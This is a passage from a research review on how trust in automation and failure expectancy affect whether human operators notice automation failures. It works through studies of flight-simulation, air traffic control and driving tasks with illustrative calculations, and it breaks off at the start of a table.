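Yang and colleagues' memory experiment gives a rough measure of how much people change their trust. Wrong recommendations lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, about three times as much as correct ones raised it. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do. This agrees with Lee and Moray's results and with the sharp fall in trust that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found after a decision aid's first error.

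This could happen even if participants gave failures and successes equal weight. A hypothetical operator follows the Bayesian model with equal weights, starts from one notional success and one notional failure, and has trust of about 0.75 throughout. Over the 39 changes in the experiment, this operator would lose an average of 4.8 points at a failure and gain 1.6 at a success. Both figures lie within the range of the real averages. The losses are three times as large as the gains only because trust at 0.75 can fall three times as far as it can rise.

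The comparison is crude, since a mark on a line isn't a probability and real participants' trust varied. Still, it gives no sign that trust was slow to change. Participants changed their trust about as much as the evidence warranted for an aid of constant reliability, as theirs was. But they had been told that the aid was imperfect, it failed often, and feedback on each trial let them work out whether it had been right. An operator facing the first failure of an apparently perfect system has none of these advantages.

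The loss of trust also depended on the consequences of the aid's error. When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant abandoned a correct answer to follow it, and by 3.7 if the participant kept the correct answer. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so the error was equally informative about its reliability. An operator who catches a failure in time may similarly lose less trust than one who suffers its consequences.

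Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the timing of a single error. They showed 364 people a sequence of 14 images with an AI system's classifications and asked them to imagine they were military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. For some participants, the system made no errors. For the rest, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous at the start, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

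Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, after 13 correct classifications. If trust had strong inertia, an error that late would hardly matter. In the military scenario, trust after a severe final error was 0.85 points, or a fifth of the scale's length, lower than in the matching group that saw no error. Average trust after a mild final error was 3.35, and in the social media scenario no comparison between conditions was statistically significant. The effect of a failure seems to depend on its kind and on what is at stake, so no single figure for trust inertia is likely to hold across settings.

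These results also count against the simplest Bayesian model, in which 13 successes and one failure produce the same trust in any order. But the effect of order was small overall, with average trust of 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. People rated their trust only once, so it is unclear how this difference arose. Those who saw the error first may have lost as much trust as those who saw it late and regained it over the next 13 images, or they may never have lost much. The groups were also small, with about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions.

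Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, found a similar recency effect in a simulated farm vehicle. Participants steered by hand while an imperfect automated system helped them avoid collisions. The system's errors occurred throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. Participants trusted the system less and thought it was less reliable when the errors were more recent. Since trust and perceived reliability changed together, the result doesn't favour the trust account over the expectancy account. It does suggest that people give recent failures more weight than old successes, whereas if trust were slow to fall, old successes would carry more weight.

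Participants' behavior was less uniform than their self-reports. Their reliance depended on whether the system tended to give false alarms or miss obstacles, and on whether an alarm was sounding at the time. Older adults adapted to the system's characteristics but took longer. If such slow adaptation is common, a laboratory session may end before some participants have finished adjusting, and a researcher could mistake slow learning for a fixed reluctance to change.

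In the studies covered here, low trust is the most resistant to change. Researchers at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University had people use an automated system whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even after the system had become perfect. Inertia alone doesn't explain this result, although it resembles an extremely slow recovery. Inertia would keep trust low or slow its rise, but it wouldn't make trust keep falling while the automation improved.

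The researchers suggest that participants learned early on that their own judgement was better and stopped checking what the automation did. They received no feedback on its performance, so anyone who had stopped checking could not know that it had improved. If that is right, their trust did not change because they never saw the evidence, not because they gave it too little weight. The reverse could happen with reliable automation. An operator who has stopped looking at the engine gauges could keep trusting the automation through a failure because they never see it.

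Dekarske and colleagues provide some evidence that earlier experience carries over. They had 80 people search a grid for odd circles alongside a series of automated searchers, which reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the circles they had found. Including earlier trials improved predictions of trust most clearly for the group whose searchers' ability changed from trial to trial, but predictions of the next rating improved only moderately. Each colour of searcher always had the same ability, so participants could in principle have judged each one separately.

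### From trust to deference

Even if trust changes slowly, it explains a missed failure only if it makes the operator defer to the automation. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, because workload, effort and operators' confidence in their own skill also matter. In the second experiment of Lee's dissertation, a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, with allowance for individual biases, explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in participants' use of the three automatic controllers. Muir and Moray likewise found that operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted.

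The memory experiment is more like leaving a pump on automatic while a gauge shows that it has failed than like simply choosing to leave it on automatic. Of the 75 participants, 63 gave up a correct answer at least once because the aid recommended the wrong one, and 63 kept a correct answer against wrong advice at least once, so most did both. Participants' only evidence against the aid was their own memory, which they had reason to doubt. The experimenters did not report whether people deferred more when they trusted the aid more.

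People's general tendency to trust automation poorly predicts who will defer to it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who measured this tendency with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with a high tendency to trust detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with a low tendency detected only 18.7 per cent. If trusting people deferred more, one would expect the opposite. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. If so, people who start with high trust can also change it more readily, and the explanation based on slow-changing trust has to rely on trust in the particular system at the time.

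Behaviour can also lag when trust does not. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which the operator's preference for automatic over manual control has its own memory:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s·d + ε(n)

Here P is the preference at step n, d is the preference that current information supports, s is the speed of adjustment and ε is random variation. If the preference starts at +1 in favour of automation, the evidence suddenly supports −1, and s is 0.2, the preference goes to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, so the operator keeps using the automation for three more steps. A researcher who saw only this delay might attribute it to trust, although trust could have collapsed at once.

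### The timing problem

Trust inertia cannot explain why an operator's trust is high when the first failure begins. All the evidence until then has been favourable, so even an operator whose trust responded instantly and perfectly to evidence would trust the automation after twenty flawless minutes. If that trust keeps the operator from looking at the gauges during a ten-second failure, the high level of trust may have caused the miss, but the miss was not caused by trust changing slowly.

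Inertia can contribute to a missed failure only after the operator has received some contrary evidence. The operator may have such evidence when a failure unfolds over time, when they see signs of an error but dismiss them, or when an earlier failure has already occurred. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. A failure that lasts a day leaves plenty of time for trust to lag behind the evidence. But inertia explains the crew's mistake only if they noticed signs that the ship was off course and discounted them, not if they never checked.

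The Bayesian model shows how inertia in trust could delay a response. Suppose an operator has seen 20 successes, looks at a failing gauge every 2 seconds, counts each abnormal reading as a new failure and intervenes once trust falls below 0.5. If each reading counts once, the operator needs 21 readings to intervene, which takes about 42 seconds. If each reading counts ten times, the operator needs only 3, which takes about 6 seconds. If the failure stays visible for 10 seconds, the operator therefore catches it only with the heavier weighting.

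The weak point of this example is that the operator waits for trust to fall before acting. An operator who recognises that a gauge needs correcting can correct it and still trust the automation in general. Trust can cause a miss only if it affects how the operator interprets the reading. This is plausible in Molloy and Parasuraman's engine-monitoring task, because a needle outside the normal range did not prove a failure until the automation had left it there for too long. A trusting operator might reasonably have waited a few more seconds.

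Inertia matters most for later failures. If trust falls slowly, an operator who notices the first failure should stay nearly as trusting as before and is likely to miss the second as well, which would produce repeated misses rather than a first-failure effect. Lee and Moray's trust ratings fell sharply and recovered slowly, which fits better with an operator who is wary after the first failure.

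## Whether expectancy and trust are different causes, and what each predicts

In the simplest Bayesian model, failure expectancy is 1 minus trust, so there the two accounts are the same. They differ only if trust includes something that failure expectancy leaves out and that affects whether operators catch failures.

### One belief or two

Some definitions make trust and expectancy the same thing. Lee and See collect definitions from research on trust between people, and several treat trust as an expectation. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, for example, tie it to the subjective probability a person assigns to future events. If trust in the engine automation is only the operator's estimate of how likely it is to keep working, there is no point in asking whether trust or expectancy caused a miss.

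Lee and See treat trust as a partly emotional attitude that rests on several beliefs, only one of which is failure expectancy.

Failure expectancy and trust can also change at different times. Failure expectancy concerns the next period, so it can rise and fall within minutes. A driver who knows that an automated car's sensors work badly in fog will expect trouble on entering a fog bank and stop expecting it on the other side. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to mean how closely trust follows such changes in the automation's capability. A driver whose trust has low temporal specificity will trust the car as much inside the fog as outside it.

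Stakes also matter to trust. Lee and See's definition of trust applies to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, so an operator who loses nothing if the automation fails has little need for trust, however likely the failure is.

None of this shows that the additional ingredients of trust affect monitoring. To test that, experimenters would have to change trust without changing failure expectancy. They might do so with a written description of the automation's purpose, since Lee and See report that operators in one of Muir and Moray's experiments started with high purpose-based trust after reading such a description. But people also infer performance from purpose. Operators who read that engineers built the system specially for this job may conclude that it seldom fails, in which case the description has changed both trust and failure expectancy. The experimenters would therefore need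 to ask operators how often they expect the system to fail, both before and after they read the description.

It is tempting to measure both and let statistics separate them, but measurement error makes this unreliable. Suppose that operators have only one belief about the automation, which correlates at 0.6 with how seldom they look at the gauges. A trust rating and a failure estimate (reversed, so that high means reliable) each measure that belief imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors. Each measure then correlates with looking at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and they correlate with each other at 0.64. The correlation between trust and looking, with the failure estimate held constant, is

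(0.48 − 0.48 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.64²)) ≈ 0.26

A researcher with enough participants would conclude that trust matters over and above expectancy, although by construction there is nothing over and above it.

### Three causal structures

If trust and expectancy do differ, they could lead to a miss in several ways. Operators might look away because they trust the automation to manage. Or they might look less because they expect no failure, and give high trust ratings for the same reason, in which case trust itself would not contribute to the miss. Or expectancy might determine where operators look, while trust determines how they respond to what they see.

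| Structure | Causal path | What happens if trust rises and failure expectancy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trust steers attention | Clean record → low expectancy → high trust → fewer looks | Operators look less and miss more |
| Expectancy drives both | Clean record → low expectancy → fewer looks; low expectancy → high trust | Looks and misses stay the same |
| Each acts at its own stage | Low expectancy → fewer looks; high trust → acceptance of what the automation does | Looks stay the same, but operators act less often on the errors they see |

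Lee and See's diagram of trust fits none of the three exactly, because it shows trust affecting both which information people select and how they interpret it. That could be right, in which case an experiment that found an effect of trust on one would not rule out an effect on the other.

If expectancy drives both trust and missed failures, a campaign to make operators less trusting won't prevent misses unless it also changes how often they think the automation fails. If expectancy and trust act at different stages, getting operators to look more will prevent some misses but not others.

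### A distrustful operator and a trusting one

Suppose an operator thinks the engine automation is badly made and expects it to fail at any moment, but also has a joystick task that needs correcting every second. A gauge fails while the operator is looking at the joystick display, and the operator misses it. People do end up in this position. Wickens notes in his lecture slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, that people use automation they distrust when workload is high or their employer requires it, and that the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is often low.

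The joystick task was enough to make the operator miss a failure despite expecting one and not having high trust in the automation, so neither high trust nor low failure expectancy is necessary for a miss. Misses under heavy workload are therefore weak evidence of what operators believed. To test the effect of those beliefs, experimenters would have to compare equally busy operators whose beliefs differ.

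Experimenters could test an operator who trusts the automation completely by blanking every other display when the gauge fails, so that the operator looks straight at it. If the operator corrects the fault, high trust does not prevent a response once the evidence is in view, and any effect of trust on misses must come from keeping the operator's eyes elsewhere. That would count against the idea that trust causes misses by making operators less likely to accept evidence they have seen.

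If the operator looks at the gauge and does nothing, the interpretation depends on whether he or she noticed the reading. The experimenters could test this by asking the operator to read the gauge aloud. An operator who can't report the reading didn't notice it, and low expectancy might explain why, because people are slower to recognise what they don't expect. If the operator reads out an abnormal value but leaves the automation in charge, he or she has discounted it, as the trust account predicts.

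Even discounting is weaker evidence for trust than it seems, because expectancy also affects how an operator should interpret a reading. Suppose that an operator puts the chance that the automation has failed at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the needle is out of range on 95 per cent of looks when the automation has failed, and on 2 per cent when it is working, because it takes a few seconds to correct an ordinary deviation. After one abnormal reading, the operator should put the chance of failure at only 4.5 per cent, and might sensibly wait. An operator who started at 1 in 10 should put the chance at 84 per cent after the same reading.

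A second abnormal reading, if it is independent of the first, raises the more confident operator's estimated probability of a failure from 4.5 to 69 per cent. Low expectancy can therefore explain why an operator ignores one reading, but it does not easily explain why they ignore several in a row. The clearest evidence that trust is a separate cause would be an operator who says the automation has probably failed but defers to it anyway. Even then, experimenters would have to rule out other motives, such as fear of being blamed for overriding it.

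### What each account predicts

The table below compares the two accounts in the forms that differ most. In the expectancy column, operators miss failures because they don't look. In the trust column, they may look, but they defer to the automation because their trust changes slowly.

| Observation | Low failure expectancy | Slow-changing trust | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze before the failure | Operators look at the automated display less as the clean run gets longer | Looking need not decline | No |
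| Gaze during the failure | Most operators who miss it never look at the failing display | Many operators who miss it look at the failing display | No |
| Trust just before the failure | High, because the record is clean | High, because the record is clean | Yes |
| Trust after an unnoticed failure | No drop, because the operator has learned nothing new | No drop, because the operator has learned nothing new | Yes |
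| Effect of competing tasks | Misses are common with competing tasks and rare without them | Misses remain common without competing tasks | No |
| Silent failure against wrong advice | Operators miss silent failures, and follow wrong advice mainly when they have not checked the raw data | Operators follow wrong advice even after checking the raw data | No |
| Second failure | Operators catch it more often if they noticed the first and it comes soon afterwards | Operators miss it almost as often, because trust has hardly fallen | No |

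High trust ratings just before a missed failure are thus no evidence for the trust account. Comparing the ratings of operators who missed the failure with those of operators who caught it is more informative, but expectancy could still explain a difference. If expectancy drives both looking and trust, operators who missed the failure will tend to have expected it less and so rated their trust higher, even if trust had no effect on whether they missed it.

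Trust that stays at 9 out of 10 through a failure may also seem slow to change only because the operator missed the failure, so researchers first have to establish that the operator noticed it.

If trust works by directing attention, the two accounts no longer disagree on several predictions. The trust account then also predicts fewer looks before the failure, few looks during it, and few misses when there is nothing else to look at. The timing of the second failure might still distinguish the accounts, but only if trust falls slowly. If trust falls sharply after a noticed failure, as Lee and Moray's ratings did, both accounts predict that operators will catch the second failure more often. Little except an experiment that changes trust directly could then distinguish them.

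A commission error, in which an operator follows wrong advice, supports the trust account only if there is some record that the operator opened the contradicting information and took it in. Wickens says people follow such advice without looking at the data behind it. If so, the error is again a failure to look, which low failure expectancy can explain, because an operator who expects the advice to be right has little reason to spend time checking it.

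### Why detection rates cannot decide

The most cited experiments on complacency illustrate the difficulty. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of the flight simulation described earlier, with its joystick, fuel and engine-gauge tasks. The engine automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. Participants detected 33 per cent of the automation's failures when reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected nearly all the failures, and reliability made no difference.

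*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same multi-task experiment, with 24 participants. Each 10-minute block had 16 engine malfunctions. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had 10 seconds to press the right key. High-reliability automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and low-reliability automation caught 9, leaving participants 2 or 7 failures to find in each block. Except at the very start, these were not first failures, so the results bear only indirectly on first-failure misses.

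A detection rate alone cannot separate the expectancy account from the trust account. The chance of detecting a failure is the chance of looking at the gauge in time multiplied by the chance of responding after looking. The expectancy account mainly concerns the chance of looking, while the trust account, in its distinctive form, concerns the chance of responding. Participants who detected 33 per cent of failures could have looked in time at 33 per cent and responded to all of those, looked in time at every failure and responded to 33 per cent, or had a chance of about 57 per cent at each step.

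The workload result counts against the idea that people defer to automation even with an error in front of them. If that were true, participants who had only the gauges to watch should have deferred too, since they used the same automation. Instead, they must nearly always have looked in time and responded. Molloy and Parasuraman's later single-failure experiment gave a similar result. The obvious explanation is that participants with other tasks missed failures because those tasks drew their eyes away from the gauges.

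During practice, however, participants did all three tasks by hand, and the 1992 report describes their detection of engine malfunctions as high. Detection became poor only when participants had both competing tasks and automation to watch the gauges. Practice lasted only 10 minutes, so fatigue or loss of vigilance could account for part of the difference, and so could the instructions. In training, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. Once the gauges were automated, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. Participants who neglected the gauges may have been doing roughly what the experimenters had asked, whatever they expected of the automation or felt about it.

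The trust account can also accommodate the workload result. Lee and See cite work by the psychologist Ellen Berscheid suggesting that people whose attention is overloaded tend to interpret new behaviour through familiar judgements such as trust, often without realising it. A busy participant might therefore glance at an abnormal gauge and take it for normal, while a participant with time to think would not. Trust would then matter most under load. This is coherent, but the evidence for it comes from relationships between people. The detection scores do not require this explanation, and one based on attention is simpler.

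The effect of varying reliability fits both accounts. Participants whose automation keeps changing in reliability cannot settle on a low estimate of how likely it is to fail, so they have a reason to keep monitoring it. They also have less reason to trust it, since Lee and See count predictability as part of the performance that trust rests on. The experimenters gave everyone the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between 33 and 82 per cent.

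The 1992 report found no significant difference between participants whose constant-reliability automation missed 2 malfunctions per block and those whose automation missed 7, which is harder for either account to explain. After one block in which they noticed every failure, participants following Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the automation misses the next malfunction at 0.17 in the high-reliability group and 0.44 in the low-reliability group. If they noticed only a third of the failures and counted the rest as successes, the estimates would still be 0.09 and 0.19. On the expectancy account, people who expect twice as many failures should look more, and on the trust account, people should trust automation less if it misses nearly half the malfunctions. Each group probably had only about six members, so a real difference could have gone undetected. But over the whole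 session, the variable-reliability automation missed as many malfunctions as the two constant versions did on average, so the large effect of variable versus constant reliability came from the automation's consistency rather than its overall failure rate.

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction of a consistency effect on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that people form when they first meet it and that strengthens each time they meet it in the same form. This resembles trust inertia, because the first impression outlasts evidence against it. But the impression might equally be that the gauges rarely need attention, which is a failure expectancy that has stopped updating. The detection scores cannot show whether participants formed such an impression or, if they did, what it was about.

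For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the engine automation off, leaving participants to find all 16 malfunctions in each block. Participants who had worked with constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others. Slow-changing trust could explain this, but so could expectancy, because an operator who averages over past experience would also adjust slowly. Over the previous 100 minutes, the high-reliability automation had missed 20 of 160 malfunctions. Someone who noticed every miss and followed the rule of succession would have estimated the chance of it missing the next malfunction at 0.13 when it was switched off, 0.21 after 10 minutes and 0.27 after 20, when the true figure was 1. Slow adjustment identifies trust as the cause only if expectancy adjusts quickly, and the experimenters did not ask participants about either.

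Manual performance complicates the explanation based on attention. Participants whose automation varied caught far more failures than the rest, but did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that these participants had not diverted resources from the manual tasks to monitor the gauges. If they had looked at the gauges more often, we would expect their manual performance to suffer a little. Perhaps the extra glances were too brief to affect the scores, or the groups were too small to reveal the effect. Or perhaps participants in both conditions looked equally often, and those with varying automation noticed more when they did. Any of these could be true, because the experimenters recorded only key presses and task scores, not eye movements or ratings of trust in the engine automation.

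## Where operators looked when they missed a failure

Operators who miss a failure may never have looked at it, or may have looked straight at it and done nothing. Eye-tracking can distinguish these cases because it records fixations, the brief pauses, each a fraction of a second, when the eyes rest on one spot and take in detail. But it cannot show whether an operator who fixated an abnormal reading failed to notice it or noticed it and left it to the automation.

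### Controllers who missed a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share more of the decisions about their routes. The controllers had to spot conflicts, pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, with or without an automated detection aid. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

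Controllers who missed this conflict made fewer fixations on the radar display with the aid than without it. Among those who detected it, the number of fixations did not differ between the two conditions. The radar display held the raw data, so the controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the only place where they could have found it themselves.

This is some of the best evidence for the expectancy account, because it compares how the same professionals looked at the same display with and without an aid. But the account requires operators to look less the longer the aid works without failing, and this comparison doesn't test that. Controllers may look less at the radar as soon as they have an aid, because they have been told what it does. They may also look less because they trust it.

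The contrast between the two groups is also weaker than it sounds, because a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controllers who missed the conflict made 10 fewer fixations a minute with the aid and the others made 4 fewer, each with a standard error of 4. The first drop is statistically significant and the second is not, but the difference between the drops is 6, with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance.

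### Two failures in forty minutes

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the conditions of a first-failure miss. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three feeds of sensor data that automation searched for them. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Of the participants, 34 per cent correctly identified the miss and 67 per cent the false alarm.

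The meaning of the percentages depends on whether the miss or the false alarm came first. If the miss came first, some participants had already noticed the automation fail before the false alarm, and their wariness could explain why more people detected the false alarm. If the false alarm came first, participants did worse at the second failure than at the first, which is the opposite of a first-failure effect.

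An earlier experiment suggests that the type of error may explain most of the gap, whatever the order. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) used automation that failed repeatedly, and participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. In the 40-minute task, twice as many operators overlooked the miss (66 per cent) as the false alarm (33 per cent). Unlike a false alarm, a miss does not direct the operator to the place where the automation has gone wrong.

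For participants who overlooked the earlier error, the later one was still the first failure in their experience. This was true of about two-thirds of participants when the miss came before the false alarm, and about a third when the false alarm came first.

In the eye-tracking data, participants who detected the failures spent longer looking at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it significantly more often than those who missed them. Participants who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it. If the three feeds were in a row, anyone looking from one outer feed to the other would often cross the middle one, so frequent moves to the centre may just be a sign of active scanning.

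Trust increased among participants who did not detect the failures, as expected, since the automation was still flawless as far as they knew. It decreased among those who did detect them. This decrease would be surprising if trust hardly changed after a first failure, but the direction of the change alone does not show whether trust fell as far as the evidence warranted.

### Why looking more need not cause detection

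The detectors may have looked more because they had noticed the failure, so their extra looking doesn't show that looking more helped them catch it. Two minutes centred on a failure include the minute after it began, and people who notice something wrong tend to keep looking at it. Suppose everyone looks at the failing feed for 20 seconds in the minute before the failure. In the minute after, those who have noticed nothing look for another 20 seconds, while those who have noticed the failure look for 30 seconds as they work out what is wrong. Over the two minutes, detectors will have looked for 50 seconds and the others for 40, even though the two groups behaved identically until the failure began.

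Researchers can avoid this by analysing only the time before the failure, but they would still be comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. Participants who are rested, take the experiment seriously or find the task easy may both scan more actively and recognise what they see more quickly. Looking and detection would then be correlated without one causing the other, and making a tired participant look more often might not improve detection.

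Even if looking more did help operators detect failures, the gaze record would not show why they looked more or less. An operator may neglect a display because of low failure expectancy, high trust or a demanding task elsewhere, and the record is the same in all three cases.

A better test is to change where people look and see whether they detect more. Louw and colleagues (2016) did something like this with 75 drivers of a partially automated car. Before each event, one group saw the road as usual, while the other groups had their view obscured by light fog, had it obscured by heavy fog, did a visual task in heavy fog, or did a memory task. These conditions affected where drivers first looked when asked to attend to a developing event, but the differences disappeared within a second, and crash outcomes did not differ between the groups.

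Drivers who crashed in the first critical event had an erratic pattern of fixations, so gaze was related to crashing among individuals. But the groups whose gaze the experimenters had shifted did not differ in how the event ended. The shift was so brief that this is a weak test of whether looking matters, and drivers who have just been asked to pay attention are in a very different position from an operator who expects no failure. Still, the study shows that comparing individuals and comparing experimental groups can give different results.

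### Even looks at unequal displays

According to the expectancy account, people who monitor several automated displays should look more at those that fail more often. In the 2019 experiment, Foroughi and colleagues gave 96 participants three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, under high and low workload. Participants spread their attention about evenly across the three throughout. They detected fewer failures when workload was high, but detection hardly varied with reliability.

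How strongly this counts against the account depends on how expectancy is assumed to combine with the other influences on gaze. Suppose the expectancy terms for the three displays are their true failure rates, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the displays are otherwise equal.

| Display reliability | Share of looks if expectancy is added to other terms worth 0.8 | Share of looks if expectancy multiplies the other terms |
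|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 38 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 33 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 29 per cent | 10 per cent |

The additive version, which SEEV uses, predicts a pattern of looking that an experimenter might well describe as roughly even. The multiplicative version predicts that people will look at the worst display six times as often as at the best, and the data rule that out if participants knew how reliable each display was. This is a problem for the account as an explanation of missed failures, because in the earlier calculation with a joystick and engine gauges, only the multiplicative version predicted that operators would look rarely enough to miss many 10-second failures.

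Participants may not have known which displays were more reliable. Someone who overlooks many of a display's failures will overestimate its reliability, and overestimates for three displays may be hard to tell apart. The experimenters favour an explanation they call system-wide trust, in which people who monitor several automated displays form one attitude to the whole system. This would explain why participants divided their gaze evenly among the displays. A single system-wide failure expectancy would explain it equally well, since a person who expects the same failure rate everywhere has no reason to prefer one display. The result therefore counts against the idea that people learn a separate expectancy for each display, but leaves open whether they apply trust or expectancy to the system as a whole.

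Except at the very start, none of these were first failures. The display failed on 30 per cent of occasions, so participants had many chances to discover that the automation was imperfect. Most first-failure misses happen to people who have had no such chance.

### Moving the gauges into view

In the early complacency experiments, the automated engine gauges were at the edge of the display, away from the joystick task in the middle. Participants might have missed failures simply because the gauges were inconvenient to look at. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre.

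Twelve people without pilot training did the same tasks as in those experiments. Six used automation with constant, high reliability, and six used automation whose reliability varied. The constant-reliability group still monitored poorly, but the variable-reliability group did not. There was no sign that participants had sacrificed performance on one task to do better on another.

All twelve participants had the gauges in the centre, so the comparison with gauges at the edge relies on different people in earlier experiments. Moving the gauges may have reduced the problem slightly without removing it, and groups of six are too small to show a modest benefit. But the participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same layout and did well, so the central gauges were not too hard to read.

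Misses remained common even when Duley and colleagues laid the automated task over the joystick task. In SEEV, this overlap removes most of the effort of looking from one task to the other. In the earlier two-display example, setting the effort term for the gauges to zero after a clean run raises their share of looks only from 23 to 29 per cent, so effort was not the main reason the operator seldom looked at them.

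The trust account is consistent with both results, because an operator who defers to the automation will do so wherever the gauges are. The expectancy account does not have to rely only on the idea that low expectancy makes people notice less of what they look at, because a gauge can be in view without the operator looking directly at it. People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of gaze, about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, so a participant following the marker could have a gauge close by and still not see where its needle pointed.

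### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a plainly visible but unexpected object when attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. The object must be easy to see for anyone looking for it, so people cannot have missed it because it was too small or too faint.

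The definition requires that attention be elsewhere, as it is when an operator concentrates on the joystick, and that the object be unexpected, as a failure is after a long run without one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review uses the same idea to explain how operators can look directly at information about an automated task and still overlook it. Similarly, people can open the data behind a decision aid's advice and fail to take in what they show.

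Low expectancy could make operators less likely to notice a failure if people need more evidence to recognise what they do not expect. Many models of recognition add up evidence over time until it reaches a threshold. Suppose an operator recognises a failure when the evidence makes it as likely as not, which puts the natural logarithm of the odds at 0. Suppose also that each quarter of a second spent looking at the failing gauge adds 1.5 to that logarithm. An operator who puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10 starts at −2.2 and needs two quarter-seconds. An operator who puts it at 1 in 1,000 starts at −6.9 and needs five. If both look at the gauge for half a second, only the first notices the failure.

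The values are made up, but the consequence holds generally. Low expectancy can make operators look less often and make them less likely to detect a failure when they do look. If it does both, gaze data alone would overstate how many failures they detect.

A related theory would explain both effects together. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) applies predictive processing to driving. This is the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the two. Drivers who are confident of their predictions have less need to look at the road to update them.

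In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tried to produce inattentional blindness twice in the same people. Sixty people without pilot training flew the last five minutes of a landing. A third only monitored automation that controlled the flight path and speed, a third steered while automation controlled the speed, and a third did everything by hand. About 10 seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and the experimenters asked the participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. The participants then flew a second landing, in which a small plane crossed the runway.

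| Condition (20 people each) | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 17 (85 per cent) | 9 (45 per cent) |
| Partial automation | 10 (50 per cent) | 7 (35 per cent) |
| No automation | 15 (75 per cent) | 14 (70 per cent) |

The truck appeared both through the simulated window and on the flight display, which repeated the outside view behind the instrument readings, so it must have been in view for nearly all participants. Yet 42 of the 60 did not report it. Kennedy and colleagues relied on these reports, so it is not certain that all 42 looked directly at the truck.

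The automation flew perfectly both times, so participants who missed the truck were not missing an automation failure. People flying manually, with no automation to trust, missed it almost as often as people who only had to watch, so trust in automation cannot be necessary for this kind of error.

Asking participants about the runway should have made them expect to see something there. Of the 17 people under full automation who had missed the truck, 8 caught the plane, compared with 2 of the 15 who were flying by hand. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the automation group had spare attention for the runway once they knew to watch it, and that group's ratings of mental demand and effort did go up. But a plane in the air may also be easier to see than a truck on the ground, and the study had no group that flew twice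 without being questioned, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from expectancy.

If looking without noticing left a distinct trace in eye movements, researchers could identify it from those alone. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* describes machine-learning models trained to do this for air traffic control warnings. The best model sorted cases into four types, including correct detections and cases in which the controller looked but failed to see, with 74 per cent accuracy. The models had more trouble recognising correct detections than looked-but-failed-to-see cases. The best model misclassified about a quarter of cases, so gaze is still a poor substitute for asking people what they saw.

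### Drivers who watched the hazard

The strongest evidence that looking is not enough comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 drivers in a car that steered, kept its speed and followed a lead car almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could glimpse the object on a curve about 14 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact.

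| | Drivers | What drivers learned beforehand | Reminders during the drive | What the automated car did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
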